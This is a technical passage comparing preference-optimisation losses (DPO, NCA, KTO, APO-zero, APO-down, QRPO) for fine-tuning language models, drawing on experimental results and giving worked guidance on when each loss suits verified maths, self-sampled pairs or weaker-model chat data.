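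In a small experiment, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. SFT on answers with three headings reduced this to 4.4. But DPO on pairs where the chosen answer had three headings and the rejected answer had two increased it to 81.1, because the model learned to write more headings instead of copying the number in the chosen answer. Learning only from the difference can therefore overshoot, since 81 headings is too many for almost any reader. A loss that also holds the model near the chosen answers would probably limit the overshooting, but it would also lose some of the gain.

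Geng and colleagues then built 21 datasets from pairs of Qwen 2.5 models of different sizes, always preferring the larger model's answer. They trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on these datasets with DPO. A wider gap in quality between the chosen and rejected answers led to better results, up to about 0.55 points on a five-point scale. Once the chosen answers were about as good as the trained model's own, improving them further made little difference.

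Training lowered the model's scores in only two cases, when the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers were preferred to those of the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model. All three models are much stronger than Tülu, and the likelihoods of both the preferred and rejected responses fell during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that DPO taught the model to avoid good answers. SFT, or a method such as QRPO that can raise both likelihoods, would work better here.

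Pan and colleagues found that the quality of the chosen response mattered more than that of the rejected one. They used a reward model to sort UltraFeedback responses into five levels of quality, then trained the same Tülu model with DPO on different pairings. When the rejected response was always the worst, raising the chosen response from the second-lowest level to the best increased the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the chosen response was always the best, the win rate stayed between 33.6% and 36.5% as the quality of the rejected response varied.

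The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions do. Even training on pairs with low-quality chosen responses doubled the win rate from its initial 12.7%, as Geng and colleagues' hypothesis would predict. Better chosen responses raised scores further, but mainly on AlpacaEval 2. On GSM8K, scores stayed between 78.6% and 80.4% across the four levels of chosen quality, and Geng and colleagues drew their conclusions mostly from an average over eleven benchmarks. Both studies used DPO, which can train a model on weak responses without making those responses more likely, so their results don't justify using NCA, KTO or APO-zero on such data.

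### The case for mathematics and code

The usual argument for protecting the chosen likelihood in mathematics and reasoning is that few answers are correct. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* cites several earlier studies in which DPO made models worse at these tasks.

The exact solution of the RLHF problem supports this argument if someone has verified the chosen solution. Let $p$ be the share of the reference model's solutions that are correct, and give a correct solution a reward of 1 and a wrong one a reward of 0. The ideal model then multiplies the probability of each correct solution by

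$$\frac{1}{p+(1-p)\,e^{-1/\beta}}\approx\frac1p.$$

This factor is never below 1, so a correct solution should never lose probability, however strong the model is. For a problem the model solves 30% of the time, the ideal increase is a factor of about 3.3, or 1.2 nats, much less than NCA's target of 6.9 nats at $\beta=0.1$. A small rise is enough because the same factor applies to *every* correct solution, including those that aren't in the data.

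The likelihood of one reference solution can fall without the model becoming worse at mathematics. There are usually many ways to write a correct solution, and the model's accuracy depends on their total probability. A developer can estimate that total by sampling solutions and checking the answers. If the reference solution's log-likelihood falls by 20 nats but the model solves more problems, the probability has moved to other correct solutions and the displacement is benign.

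The experimental results are mixed. Those from NCA's original tests and the comparison on UltraInteract support keeping the chosen likelihood up, but the tuned DPO runs by Gorbatovski and colleagues improved Qwen's performance in mathematics more than the pointwise losses did. MixEval-Hard contains only 38 questions from GSM8K and MATH, too few to rank the methods. The model fine-tuned on GPT-4 Turbo's answers did best on those questions, which fits the argument for raising the likelihood of strong solutions.

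Geng and colleagues also improved mathematics performance with solutions that nobody had verified. In one test, they used DPO to train Tülu to prefer the answers of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to those of its one-billion-parameter sibling. This raised Tülu's GSM8K score from 76.0% to 81.5%, although the three-billion-parameter model itself scored only 75.7%. Geng and Lambert (2026) report in their slides, *Research in the Wild*, that fine-tuning on the weak answers gave a score of 46.4%. Raising the likelihood of answers was harmful here even though the task was mathematics, so verified correctness is a better reason to keep the chosen likelihood from falling than the subject of the task.

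For code, Geng and colleagues' best dataset lowered Tülu's score on HumanEval from 86.2% to 84.4%, but raised its score on HumanEval+, which checks the same problems with more tests, from 79.8% to 81.7%. These small and opposite changes don't support a separate rule for code. If a chosen program passes a thorough set of tests, the argument for verified solutions applies to it too.

### Three worked decisions

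**Verified mathematics solutions.** Suppose the model solves 30% of the problems, every chosen solution is correct, and every rejected one is wrong. NCA is a sensible first choice because its upward push on a correct solution grows when that solution loses probability. The fading push of KTO and APO-zero is unnecessary when the labels are reliable. A tuned DPO run is still a worthwhile comparison.

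The most important measure to track is accuracy on held-out problems, computed from sampled solutions. The second is the share of chosen solutions with a negative log-ratio, because the average log-ratio can hide solutions that lost probability. If accuracy falls while that share grows, the loss does too little to raise the chosen likelihood or the learning rate is too high. If accuracy falls while the chosen likelihood rises, the model may be memorising the reference solutions, and training should stop earlier.

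When a judge picks the better of two answers from the model itself, the chosen response may still be mediocre. As a rough guide, at $\beta=0.1$ the better of two samples exceeds the QRPO threshold 41% of the time, the best of four 65% and the best of eight 88%.

With two samples per prompt, DPO and APO-down are therefore reasonable choices, and APO-zero is worth trying because it produced the best single checkpoints. With eight samples, the case for APO-zero is much stronger. Pairs of nearly identical responses, such as two refusals, should be removed from the data first. The most useful curve to track is the judge's score for new answers from the model. A falling chosen likelihood is acceptable while that score rises, but if the score and top-ten entropy both fall, that is a reason to stop. Kim and colleagues recommend training in rounds, with new samples and an updated reference model each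 time.

**Chat answers from weaker models.** The first step is to check that the chosen responses are worse than the model's own answers. A reward model can score the chosen response and several of the model's answers for each of a few hundred prompts. If the model's typical answer scores higher on most prompts, APO-down fits best, with DPO as the alternative. SFT, NCA, KTO and APO-zero all push the model towards the weaker answers.

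A mistake in this check does more harm if it leads to APO-down than if it leads to APO-zero. In the experiments by D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, using APO-zero instead of APO-down on weak data lowered the average score over all checkpoints by about 2.4 points, while using APO-down instead of APO-zero on CLAIR lowered it by about 8.1. On those figures, APO-down is worth using only if the odds are more than three to one that the chosen answers are worse than the model's own. This is a crude estimate from one model, but it is a reason to be cautious about APO-down.

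Under APO-down, the likelihoods of both responses should fall, so neither curve shows whether training is going well. The likelihood of a separate set of good answers, written by the model itself or a stronger one, is more informative because it should hold steady or rise. The total probability of the ten most likely tokens and the length of the answers are also worth plotting. In the experiment on CLAIR, where APO-down was the wrong choice, answers on AlpacaEval 2 grew by about 2,600 characters on average.
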